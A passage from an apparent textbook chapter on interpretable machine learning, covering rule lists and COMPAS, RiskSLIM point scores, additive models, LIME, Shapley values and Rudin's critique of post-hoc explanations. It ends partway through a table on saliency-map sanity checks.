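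Rudin helped develop CORELS, so similar results from other researchers matter. Angelino and colleagues report that Dressel and Farid (2018) matched the accuracy of COMPAS with a linear model that used only age and prior convictions. But the comparison covers one county and reduces COMPAS's ten-point score to a yes or no, so it doesn't show that the full score is useless to a judge.

The news organisation ProPublica had accused COMPAS of bias because it wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones. The CORELS lists do the same, although race is not among their inputs. Angelino and colleagues note that the black defendants in these data tended to be younger and had more recorded crimes, 4.4 on average compared with 2.6. Anyone can trace the disparity through the three rules and argue about whether a court should count prior offences in this way. Angelino and colleagues say it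 is unclear whether their own lists are fair.

Researchers studying COMPAS first have to work out its formula. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) partially reconstructed it and found that the score does not seem to depend linearly on age, contrary to statements by COMPAS's creator. ProPublica's analysis had assumed a linear relationship. When Rudin and her colleagues allowed for a nonlinear effect of age, they found that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race.

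### Point scores

Judges and doctors often want a probability rather than the yes or no that a rule list gives. A point score provides a probability through arithmetic that people can do in their heads. Point scores are much older than machine learning. In 1928, the sociologist Burgess published one for predicting parole violations, and experts still write some by hand. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, developed RiskSLIM, an algorithm that learns point scores from data. They used it on the records of 22,530 released prisoners to predict whether each would be arrested again within three years.

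| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | +1 |
| At least 5 prior arrests | +1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A man who leaves prison at 22 with six prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, gets one point for having at least two arrests, another for at least five, and a third for his age. His total is 3, so his predicted risk is 88.1 percent. A man of 45 with the same record loses a point for his age instead, so his total is 1 and his predicted risk is 50 percent.

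The second table comes from the logistic function. If $s$ is the total number of points plus a constant, which is −1 here, then

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Each extra point multiplies the odds of rearrest by $e$, or about 2.7. To choose the points, RiskSLIM minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + \lambda \times \text{number of items}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a person who was rearrested and −1 for anyone else. This is the earlier penalty on size with a different measure of error, one that punishes confident mistakes more heavily. If someone with 4 points stays out of trouble, the loss is 3.05, but for someone with 2 points it is only 1.31. In the experiments, Ustun and Rudin also required every item's points to be whole numbers from −5 to 5 and limited the number of items.

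The restriction to whole numbers makes the problem hard. An easier method is to fit an ordinary logistic regression and round its weights, but this worked badly on the prisoners' records. Simple rounding turned most of the small weights into zeros and left a score with one item. Given one prisoner who was rearrested and one who wasn't, that score ranked the rearrested prisoner higher 55.5 percent of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 69.9 percent for RiskSLIM's score. Scaling up the weights before rounding kept five items and ranked people almost as well as RiskSLIM, but the predicted risks were off by 24.2 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for RiskSLIM.

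Doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital worked with the researchers on a score for predicting seizures in intensive care. They insisted that a history of seizures never lower the predicted risk, and that a later version use no more than four items. A fifth item would have improved ranking performance from 80.1 to 81.6 percent, but they decided the gain wasn't worth the extra time it could take to read a patient's brain recording. Because the algorithm found the best score under each set of restrictions, the doctors could see how much each restriction reduced performance.

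### Additive models

The rearrest score gives no points for a first arrest, one point from the second arrest and two from the fifth. Plotted against the number of arrests, this is a staircase with two steps. A linear model would have a straight line instead. An additive model allows each feature a curve of any shape and adds up the results:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = b + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

In the loan example, $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the probability of default, $b$ is a constant and $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$. The function $g$ converts a probability into log-odds, so that the sum can take any value.

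A widely used model of this kind is the explainable boosting machine, from Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how it learns the curves, which all start flat. For each past loan, the algorithm calculates the gap between the outcome, 1 for default and 0 for repayment, and the current predicted probability. It trains a very small tree to predict these gaps from income alone, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the income curve. Then it recalculates the gaps and does the same for debt, then late payments, then income again, often for hundreds of rounds.

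A tree that splits only on income is a step function of income, and so is the sum of a thousand such trees. The bank can therefore replace the trees with one table of values per feature. Updating the features in turn, in small steps, also matters when features are correlated. If high earners tend to have larger debts, small steps keep the model from assigning the whole shared effect of income and debt to whichever feature it updates first.

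Some effects depend on two features together. For example, a large debt may be harmless except for people who also pay late. After fitting the single-feature curves, the algorithm looks for pairs of features that would explain some of the remaining gaps and adds a term $f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$ for each useful pair. Each term is a grid of values, usually shown as a heatmap. Finally, the algorithm repeats the procedure on different samples of the data and averages the curves, which makes them less sensitive to a few unusual loans.

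Suppose the curve for late payments looks like this:

| Late payments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the log-odds of default | −0.8 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +1.2 |

The constant is −0.85, and an applicant's income and debt contribute −0.2 and +0.4. With three late payments, the sum is −0.85 − 0.2 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 0.55, which gives a default probability of 63 percent. With one late payment, the sum would be −0.95 and the probability 28 percent. Unless late payments also appear in a pairwise term, going from one to three adds 1.5 to the log-odds for every applicant, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. The change in probability is smaller for applicants who were already very safe or very risky. Most of the increase on the curve comes with the third late payment, so the bank might check how many borrowers had exactly two or three before relying on that jump.

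Pairwise terms make the curves for single features harder to interpret, because different curves can give the same predictions. Suppose another model has a pairwise term that adds 0.4 to the log-odds of people who have both many late payments and high debt, and nothing to anyone else's. Its separate curves for the two features are flat. The same model can be written by adding 0.1 to the constant and letting each feature add 0.1 when it is high and subtract 0.1 when it is low. The pairwise term then adds 0.1 when both features are high or both are low, and subtracts 0.1 otherwise. Every applicant gets the same output as before, but both curves now rise.

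Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, avoid this ambiguity by moving as much as possible out of the pairwise terms and into the single-feature curves. To do this, they repeatedly subtract the average of each row and column of the grid. The result depends on whether the averages weight every cell equally or by the number of people in it. So even when a reader has the exact model, the effect a feature's curve appears to show depends partly on this choice of weighting.

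The same paper shows that an ordinary ensemble of trees becomes an additive model with pairwise terms if no path through a tree has more than two splits. Such a model can still have too many terms to read easily. With ten features, there can be up to 55 curves and heatmaps, and Yang and colleagues suggest removing those that hardly affect the output.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues used an additive model with pairwise terms to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, to help doctors decide whom to admit. About 10 percent of pneumonia patients die, but those at low risk can take antibiotics at home (Caruana, 2017). In the model, having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of death.

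Researchers had seen this pattern in the mid-1990s, when one of several kinds of model they compared on the problem produced a readable rule that expressed it. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They also knew that the rule probably arose because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did so well that their death rate was lower than other patients'. A neural network had predicted more accurately, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because it had learned from the same records and had probably picked up the same pattern, perhaps along with others that nobody had noticed.

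The model correctly captured a pattern in its data, since patients with asthma died less often. An insurer who wanted to forecast deaths under the hospitals' existing practice could have kept the asthma term, but a doctor who used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that made these patients low-risk. The records do not show what would have happened to them without that care, so the model could not learn it.

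A reader can see from the model that the asthma term is negative, but needs medical knowledge to recognize this as a problem. Asthma is an easy case because any doctor would find the negative term surprising. A panel of experts might miss a misleading value for an obscure blood test, even when looking at the curve.

Once someone has spotted the problem, an additive model is easy to change. Caruana says in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare* that the model's modular form lets people recognise such patterns and remove them. Doctors can set the asthma term to zero and leave the other curves as they are. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be less safe, because features that go with asthma, such as other breathing problems, could take over part of its effect. Setting the term to zero is a stopgap, since it treats patients with asthma as if they were at average risk.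 Doctors would have to find the right positive value from other evidence or their own judgement.

Whether a model should include a term can also depend on what the model is for. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained an explainable boosting machine to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and sex was its fourth most important feature. They thought sex should not influence this prediction, so they chose training settings that penalised differences between men and women in the model's outputs. Sex fell to tenth place, and the model ranked people almost as well as before. Liyanage and Thayasivam did not apply the penalty to their model of heart disease, where sex is medically relevant.

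## Surrogate models and other explanations made after training

Doctors could find the asthma term because their model was additive. A neural network or a forest of 500 trees has no such term, but an analyst can still run it on any input and record the output. In most post-hoc methods, the analyst chooses inputs, runs the model on them and summarises the outputs. The methods differ in their inputs and summaries, so analysts can use them to answer different questions about the model.

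### Imitating the whole model

The small tree that imitates the bank's network is a global surrogate because it covers all kinds of input. It learns from the network's outputs for past applicants rather than from records of who repaid. The analyst measures its fidelity on new applicants.

A surrogate tree has an advantage over a tree trained on real outcomes because the model it imitates can easily label more cases. An ordinary tree runs short of data as it grows. Five levels of yes-or-no questions, for example, divide 6,000 borrowers into 32 groups of fewer than 200 on average. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating additional cases. To choose a question for heavily indebted applicants with many late payments, it generates artificial applicants like these and has the network classify them. It uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each question. However, it draws each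 feature separately, so some of the artificial applicants may be unlike any real applicant.

TREPAN also grows the tree at the leaf that accounts for the most disagreement with the network. It scores each leaf by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf that receives 40 percent of cases and disagrees with the network on 10 percent of them scores 0.04, so TREPAN splits it before a leaf that receives 10 percent of cases and disagrees on 30 percent of them, which scores 0.03. The same procedure can imitate a forest, a nearest-neighbour model or, with some changes, an agent's policy.

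### Fidelity is not accuracy

Suppose the bank's network is right on 900 of 1,000 test cases and the surrogate matches its output on 920. The surrogate could be more or less accurate than the network, depending on which 80 cases they differ on.

There are only two possible outputs, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. If all 80 disagreements are cases that the network got right, the surrogate is right on 900 − 80 = 820. If all 80 are among the network's 100 mistakes, the surrogate corrects them and is right on 900 + 80 = 980. In general, if $k$ of the disagreements are corrections, the number of cases the surrogate gets right is

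$$900 - (80 - k) + k = 820 + 2k$$

A fidelity of 92 percent is therefore compatible with any accuracy from 82 to 98 percent.

In one of Craven and Shavlik's experiments, the TREPAN tree was nearly as accurate as the network, but many of its errors were different. The task was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The network was right on 90.6 percent of test examples and the tree on 87.6 percent, but they agreed on only 85.7 percent. Therefore, only the tree was right on about 6 percent of the examples, and only the network on about 9 percent.

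The tree's corrections are useful to someone who wants to replace the network, but each one is an error if the tree is meant to explain the network. The surrogate that is right on 980 cases hides 80 of the network's 100 mistakes, which are probably what a regulator would most want to know about.

A surrogate can also have high fidelity but explain very little. If the network approves 92 percent of applicants, a tree that approves everyone agrees with it 92 percent of the time but explains none of the refusals. Measuring fidelity separately for approvals and refusals helps reveal this problem.

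### Imitating the model near one input: LIME

A small tree usually can't follow a large network everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed imitating it only in the neighbourhood of the input that needs explaining. Their method is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". To explain the output of a model $f$ for an input $x$, it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

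$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Each $z$ is an altered copy of $x$, and $z'$ is a simplified description of that copy. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between the copy and the original grows, from 0.78 at distance $\sigma/2$ to 0.02 at $2\sigma$. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complicated explanations as $\lambda$ penalises large trees. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models for $g$ and set a hard limit on the number of features.

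One of their examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "atheism" and "Christianity". LIME explains its output for one post as follows:

1. Describe the post as a list of words, each of them present.
2. Make several thousand copies, and delete a random selection of words from each.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to "atheism".
4. Weight each copy by its similarity to the original post.
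5. Pick a handful of words that best predict the recorded probabilities, and fit a weighted linear model to them.

The explanation is the list of words with their weights. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one output of a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes to explain one output of a large image network.

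The newsgroup classifier was right on 94 percent of test posts. But the words that LIME picked out for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. On a fresh collection of web pages about religion, the classifier was right on only 57.3 percent. A second classifier, trained after the researchers removed many such words, did worse on the newsgroup test (88.6 percent) and better on the web pages (69.0 percent). Lay people who compared explanations of the two were good at telling which would do better in the real world, even though that classifier had the lower test score.

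In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to call anything in snow a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same pictures, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Some of the change may come from looking at the pictures a second time, but the change was large, and the students who mentioned snow were correct.

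The result depends on the pieces the analyst chooses. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain this, because the colour is everywhere. The choice is less visible with tables of numbers. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) describes how LIME by default divides each feature into four bins with equal numbers of training records, then describes each altered copy of a record by which of its values stay in the same bin as the original. The weight for income then reflects the effect of being in this applicant's income bracket, rather than directly reflecting the effect of earning a little more. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), if the model being explained is linear, LIME's weight for a feature is proportional to the model's own coefficient, but the factor between them depends on the bins and can be zero.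 Changing the number of bins can therefore remove a feature from the explanation even though the model uses it.

### Dividing the output among the features: Shapley values

LIME's weights need not add up to anything in particular. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the whole output among the features. The game theorist Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way for players who have earned something together to share it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them popular in machine learning under the name SHAP. The players are the features, and the share of feature $j$ is

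$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are "present". The fraction comes from counting the orders in which the features can be added one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders.

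A model usually can't run with a feature missing, so the missing feature needs a substitute value. In the simplest version, that value comes from a fixed reference input, the baseline. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this version Baseline Shapley.

Suppose the bank calculates a risk score by multiplying an applicant's number of late payments, $x_1$, by the applicant's debt in years of income, $x_2$, so the model is $f = x_1 x_2$. An applicant with three late payments and debts of one year's income is at the point (3, 1) and has a score of 3. The baseline is an applicant with no late payments and no debt, who has a score of 0. The two features can be introduced in either order.

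| Order of arrival | Change when late payments arrive | Change when debt arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, then debt | $f(3,0) - f(0,0) = 0$ | $f(3,1) - f(3,0) = 3$ |
| Debt, then late payments | $f(3,1) - f(0,1) = 3$ | $f(0,1) - f(0,0) = 0$ |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each feature gets 1.5, and together they account for the full difference of 3 between the applicant and the baseline.

### Two answers about the same model

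A local linear fit to the same model at the same point gives different numbers. For small changes $a$ and $b$,

$$f(3+a,\ 1+b) = (3+a)(1+b) = 3 + a + 3b + ab$$

If $a$ and $b$ vary independently and symmetrically around zero, the product $ab$ averages out and has no effect on the fitted slopes. The slopes are 1 for late payments and 3 for debt. The Shapley values were 1.5 and 1.5. (LIME's standard version for tables would not return 1 and 3 either, because of the bins. A variant that adds random noise to the original numbers would.)

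Both methods are correct. The slopes show how the score responds to small changes in the applicant's features. Another 0.1 years of debt would add 0.3 to the score, so an applicant who wants to improve it can use them. The Shapley values divide the difference between this applicant's score and another applicant's among the features. Since a product is zero unless both factors are nonzero, the two features are equally responsible for the 3 points.

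Using either set of numbers for the other's purpose gives wrong answers. Multiplying each slope by the applicant's own value gives 1 × 3 for late payments and 3 × 1 for debt, which adds up to 6, twice the actual score. An applicant who learns that debt "contributed 1.5" may expect paying it off to lower the score by 1.5, but the score would fall by 3, to zero. Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* warns against this misreading, and also against reading a positive Shapley value as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output.

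To see why, suppose the bank changes the baseline and compares the same applicant with someone who has two late payments and debts equal to two years' income, and so has a score of 4.

| Method | Late payments | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local slopes at (3, 1) | 1 | 3 | No meaning |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Shapley values, baseline (2, 2) | 1.5 | −2.5 | −1 |

Debt now has a negative value, even though more debt still raises the score, because the applicant owes less than the person in the baseline. The −2.5 is the effect of that difference.

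Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that LIME, the regression version of SHAP, plain gradients and five other methods all fit a linear model to the black box. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they fit and in how they measure the error. Han and colleagues also prove that if the black box is not itself linear, an explanation that fits one neighbourhood well must fit some other neighbourhood badly (a "no free lunch" theorem). It is therefore pointless to look for the best explanation before choosing a neighbourhood.

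Shapley values use an odd neighbourhood, made up of every mixture of the applicant and the baseline. In the example these are (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1), and some of them may be far from both the applicant and any real person. That may be why *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) finds it unclear which region Shapley methods describe, and leaves them out when it treats gradients and LIME as linear models of a region around the input.

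### What stands in for a missing feature

Lundberg and Lee's main argument for SHAP is a uniqueness theorem. Among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The scores add up to the output. A missing feature gets a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature makes at least as much difference as before, whichever other features are present, its score does not fall. LIME with its usual weights can violate the first and third properties.

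Sundararajan and Najmi object that the theorem establishes unique Shapley values only for a given $v(S)$. Analysts define an absent feature in several ways, and each definition gives its own $v(S)$ and therefore its own Shapley values. One option is to average over baselines drawn from the data, so that the bank compares the applicant with many past applicants instead of one. Another is to average the model's output over only the past applicants who match this one on the features that are present.

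The matching version accounts for how features go together in the data, but it can give credit to features that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten available features, yet the matching version gave nonzero scores to the other seven, while baseline Shapley gave them zero. If a bank has removed age from its model but the explanation gives age a nonzero score, a regulator may wrongly conclude that the model still uses it.

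Replacing feature values without regard to how they are related can produce unrealistic cases. If income and debt are closely linked, a mixture of two applicants may combine a tiny income with an enormous debt. The training data contained no one like that, so the model's output may be arbitrary, but it still enters the average. Versions of SHAP differ in whether they measure what the model's formula depends on or what information the features carry, and analysts have to decide which they want to know.

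Computing the values exactly is expensive, since every subset of features needs its own output. With 30 features there are about a billion subsets. One remedy is to sample random orders and average the changes. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead fits a weighted linear model to a sample of subsets, as LIME does, but with weights under which the solution equals the Shapley values. For $M$ features, a subset with $m$ of them present gets the weight

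$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{m}\,m\,(M-m)}$$

Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to subsets that contain almost none or almost all of the features. LIME's weights decline as more features are removed, and Lundberg and Lee criticise them for being a rule of thumb.

### Other questions, other methods

**Permutation importance** measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. If shuffling the debt values among the applicants raises the network's error from 10 to 16 percent, the importance of debt is 6 percentage points. Unlike LIME and SHAP, permutation importance requires the true outcomes, so a feature that strongly affects the outputs without making them more accurate gets a low score. The score applies to only one model, but many different models may fit the same data equally well. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) calculates a feature's importance across all of them.

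Permutation importance measures how much the trained model relies on a feature, so a useful feature can score low and a replaceable one can score high. Suppose income and spending carry almost the same information and the network happens to use only income. Shuffling income will make its predictions much worse. Retraining the network without income may do no harm, because the new network can use spending. *Methods Overview* lists this second procedure separately, as "leave one feature out". It measures how much a feature adds to the information in the others.

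**Saliency maps** show which pixels would most affect the output if they changed slightly. For a picture that a network labels "wolf", an analyst calculates the slope of the wolf score with respect to each pixel and displays large slopes as bright spots. In the risk-score example, the equivalent is the pair of slopes 1 and 3. Making a saliency map requires access to the network's internals, but takes only about as long as running the network a few times. Lipton cautions that the map is local, so moving a single pixel may produce a very different one.

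Integrated gradients is a related method that averages the slope for each feature along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the distance the feature has moved. Between (0, 0) and (3, 1), the average slopes of the risk score are 0.5 and 1.5 and the distances are 3 and 1, so each feature's attribution is 1.5. These match the Shapley values, but the two methods can differ for other functions. Integrated gradients requires a model with slopes, so it can't be used on trees and forests, whose outputs change in jumps.

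A refused applicant is most likely to ask what would have had to be different, and **counterfactual explanations** answer that question. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterfactual as the closest input that gets a different output. If the bank refuses everyone with a risk score above 2, the applicant at (3, 1) could have got the loan with one fewer late payment or a third less debt. Anyone can check a counterfactual by running the model on it.

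The analyst's method of measuring distance across different units determines whether one late payment is a smaller change than a third of the debt. The nearest counterfactual may also be useless as advice, since nobody can undo a late payment. Search algorithms often find a counterfactual that is not the nearest. Günther and colleagues prove that an applicant can infer nothing from a counterfactual about the model's outputs for other inputs unless the abruptness with which those outputs can change is limited.

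Anchors are instead sets of facts that are enough to secure the output. An anchor for the refusal might be "at least three late payments and debts of at least one year's income". Its precision is the share of people fitting that description who get the same output, and its coverage is the share of all applicants who fit it. Here the precision is 100 percent, because everyone who fits has a score of at least 3. Dropping the condition on debt would increase coverage but reduce precision.

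**Explanation by example** shows which training cases the model represents as similar to a given case. A network's hidden layers turn each input into a list of numbers, and an analyst can find the training cases whose numbers are closest to those of the case in question. Lipton compares this to doctors citing case studies to support a treatment. The method resembles a nearest-neighbour model, except that the network, rather than the neighbours, determines the output. The neighbours only illustrate which cases the network represents as similar.

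A similar case may have had no influence on the output. Finding the training examples that did influence it is a separate task, which Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) list under "influential examples" in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*. The bank may care more about these when explaining a strange refusal, because one of them could be a mislabelled record. People need to be able to understand both kinds of example. Belle and Papantonis (2020) note in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* that pictures work well but lists of hundreds of numbers do not.

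### Explaining models that people can already read

Belle and Papantonis also give a table of common models and the post-hoc methods that suit them. For linear models, trees, rules and additive models, the entry is "Not needed". That is reasonable if the model is small and the only purpose is to find out how it works. But all the model-agnostic methods also work on readable models, and there are good reasons to use them.

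One reason to apply a post-hoc method to an interpretable model is to test the method. An analyst can read the correct explanation from such a model, whereas nobody knows the correct explanation of a large network's output. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, and checked how many of those words LIME recovered. It found over 90 percent. An earlier approach that removes words one at a time did much worse on trees, because deleting a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged. Madsen and colleagues add that when a post-hoc explanation agrees with the explanation read directly from an interpretable model, each gives some support to the other.

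Post-hoc methods are also useful for readable models, because reading a model doesn't directly answer every question about it. A rule list shows why one applicant was refused, but not which features matter most across all applicants, since that depends on how many people each rule applies to. Permutation importance measures how much each feature matters overall. A bank choosing between a tree and a network may want to compare them in the same terms. It can't compare the tree's questions with the network's weights, but it can compute the same kind of feature scores for both.

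Even the bank's two-question tree can give a misleading reason. An applicant with one late payment and large debts is refused by the path "no more than two late payments, and debts above half a year's income". The first condition is true but irrelevant, because applicants with more than two late payments are also refused. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) reduces such paths to a smaller set of conditions that still guarantees the output, which in this case is the debt condition alone.

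## Whether an explanation made afterwards is true to the model

An applicant can see the actual reason for a refusal by reading the bank's two-question tree, but has to trust that an explanation of the bank's network describes the network accurately. Rudin argues that nobody should rely on explanations made afterwards when the stakes are high.

### Rudin's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. An explanation that was completely faithful to a model would equal the model, so the bank could discard the original and use the explanation.
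2. The explanation of a black box is simpler than the black box, so it must be wrong somewhere.
3. A reader cannot tell whether a particular explanation is one of the wrong ones.
4. People who cannot trust the explanation cannot trust the black box either, so they should not use it for important decisions.

An explanation that agrees with the black box for 90 percent of people is wrong for the other 10 percent, and a refused applicant doesn't know which group they are in.

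The first step holds for surrogates, which is what Rudin means by explanations. A tree that gave the network's output for every possible applicant could replace the network. But many explanations are not models. For example, "You would have got the loan with one fewer late payment" is a claim about the network's output for two inputs, and it can be entirely true while leaving out almost everything else about the network.

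Rudin also objects that partial explanations may leave out too much. In one example, two saliency maps of the same picture look almost identical, though one marks the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. Both maps may correctly mark the pixels that affect the scores, but they don't show why the husky's score is higher. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which hides this problem.

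The second step is usually true of a small surrogate for a large network. A tree with 15 questions sorts applicants into at most 16 groups, and the network's output may vary within a group. But a large network sometimes computes a simple function, which a small tree may match exactly. Rudin would then tell the bank to use the tree. A local explanation can also be exact. Many networks, called ReLU networks, consist of units that replace negative numbers with zero and pass positive ones through unchanged. The function such a network computes is made of linear pieces, so a linear explanation can be exactly right within one piece. It becomes wrong past the edge of that piece, and the applicant usually has no idea where the edge is.

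The third step does not account for a simple check. The bank can run both the network and the surrogate on the applicant's record. If the network refuses the application and the surrogate approves it, the surrogate cannot explain the refusal, and the bank should withhold the surrogate's explanation. At 95 percent fidelity, one applicant in twenty would get no explanation, which is a real drawback, but the error would not be hidden. The check cannot detect a surrogate that matches the network's output for a different reason.

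The fourth step is too strong as a general claim. A bad explanation removes one reason to trust the network but leaves others, such as a long record of accurate predictions. The step is more convincing when someone has a right to contest the decision. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, points out that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation that a different system produced, and the challenge may not affect the decision.

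Leonelli accepts Rudin's criticisms but thinks the remedy is no longer available in many domains, because nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Leonelli proposes instead that experts write down the relevant factors and their probabilities in advance, as a Bayesian network. The language model would extract facts from documents and phrase the result, while the Bayesian network did the reasoning. Translating reliably between the two is still an open problem.

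### Right outputs from the wrong features

Rudin's main example of a wrong reason is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, with race, age and criminal history as inputs. Race helped to predict the scores, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after taking age and criminal history into account. But race is correlated with both of these in the data, so a model fitted to the scores can use race to predict them even if COMPAS does not use race.

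One might expect that including age in the linear model would solve this problem. It does so only if the effect of age is a straight line. Suppose a secret formula gives a score of 8 to anyone under 25 and 2 to everyone else. In group A, half the people are 20 and half are 60, while everyone in group B is 40. The average age is 40 in both groups, so a straight line in age predicts the same average score for both. The true averages are 5 and 2. A linear model can make up the difference with a term for the group:

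$$\text{score} = 2 + 3\,[\text{group A}] - 0.15\,(\text{age} - 40)$$

The bracket is 1 for members of group A and 0 for everyone else. This model gives 8 to the 20-year-olds in group A and 2 to everyone else, so it gets every score right and its fidelity on these people is 100 percent. But it adds three points for belonging to group A, even though membership has no effect on the real score.

This is probably close to what happened with COMPAS, which does not seem to depend linearly on age. The dispute does not affect ProPublica's other finding, about wrongly flagged defendants, because ProPublica reached it by comparing scores with later arrests, without using a surrogate.

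Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. In the example, the term for group A is part of an accurate summary of who gets which score, but it is a mistake to read that summary as a list of what the formula uses.

### Useful falsehoods

Some philosophers reply that an explanation can misdescribe a model and still help people understand it. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, grants that LIME's linear models work differently from the networks they explain and sometimes give different outputs. But scientists learn a great deal from theories with the same two faults. An example is the ideal gas law,

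$$PV = nRT$$

which relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of an amount $n$ of gas, with a constant $R$. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract each other. There are no such molecules, yet students who learn that halving the volume roughly doubles the pressure at a constant temperature understand gases better than before.

Fleisher describes three ways in which idealisations, or deliberate falsehoods, help people understand, and finds all three in LIME. Idealisations can make a description simple enough to follow. They can also mark what makes no important difference, as when the gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero or LIME greys out most of a picture. Finally, they can remove real influences to make another one easier to see. For example, biologists explain why vampire bats share food with a model in which the population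 is infinite and reproduces asexually, to bring out the long-term benefit of sharing. LIME similarly ignores the effects of large changes to an applicant's record so that the effects of small changes stand out.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also answers Rudin by noting that scientists have not traditionally required their models to be strictly true, and tries to distinguish idealisations from deceptive explanations.

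The comparison with science shows that an inaccurate explanation can be good, but it doesn't show whether a given LIME explanation is good. Physicists know when the gas law fails and can compare it with a more accurate equation. A loan officer usually doesn't know which cases a LIME explanation covers. Fleisher agrees that explanations must earn trust as scientific models do, partly by making accurate predictions, and accepts that successful uses may be rare at present. Fleisher also thinks that a bank owes a refused applicant the true reason. If the bank blames low income when something else caused the refusal, it has wronged the applicant, even if the idealisation might help an analyst.

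An explanation can also be useful as a hypothesis. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of drug discovery, where researchers use feature scores to find stretches of a genome that may be responsible for producing a protein, then test the idea in the laboratory. A misleading explanation therefore wastes an experiment. The students who suspected that Ribeiro's classifier recognised wolves by the snow could likewise have tested their idea by pasting a husky into a snowy scene. In a bail hearing, normally no one tests the explanation like this before the decision. Madsen and colleagues would prefer intrinsic interpretability for such critical applications.

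### Replacing the network with noise

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used this idea in two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output, until no learned weights were left. At each stage they compared the new saliency map with the original. They randomised Inception v3, which recognises objects in photographs, in 17 steps. They also tested smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

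In the second test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7, and trained a new network on them. This network memorised more than 95 percent of the labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Its saliency maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

| Method | Maps after the weights become random |
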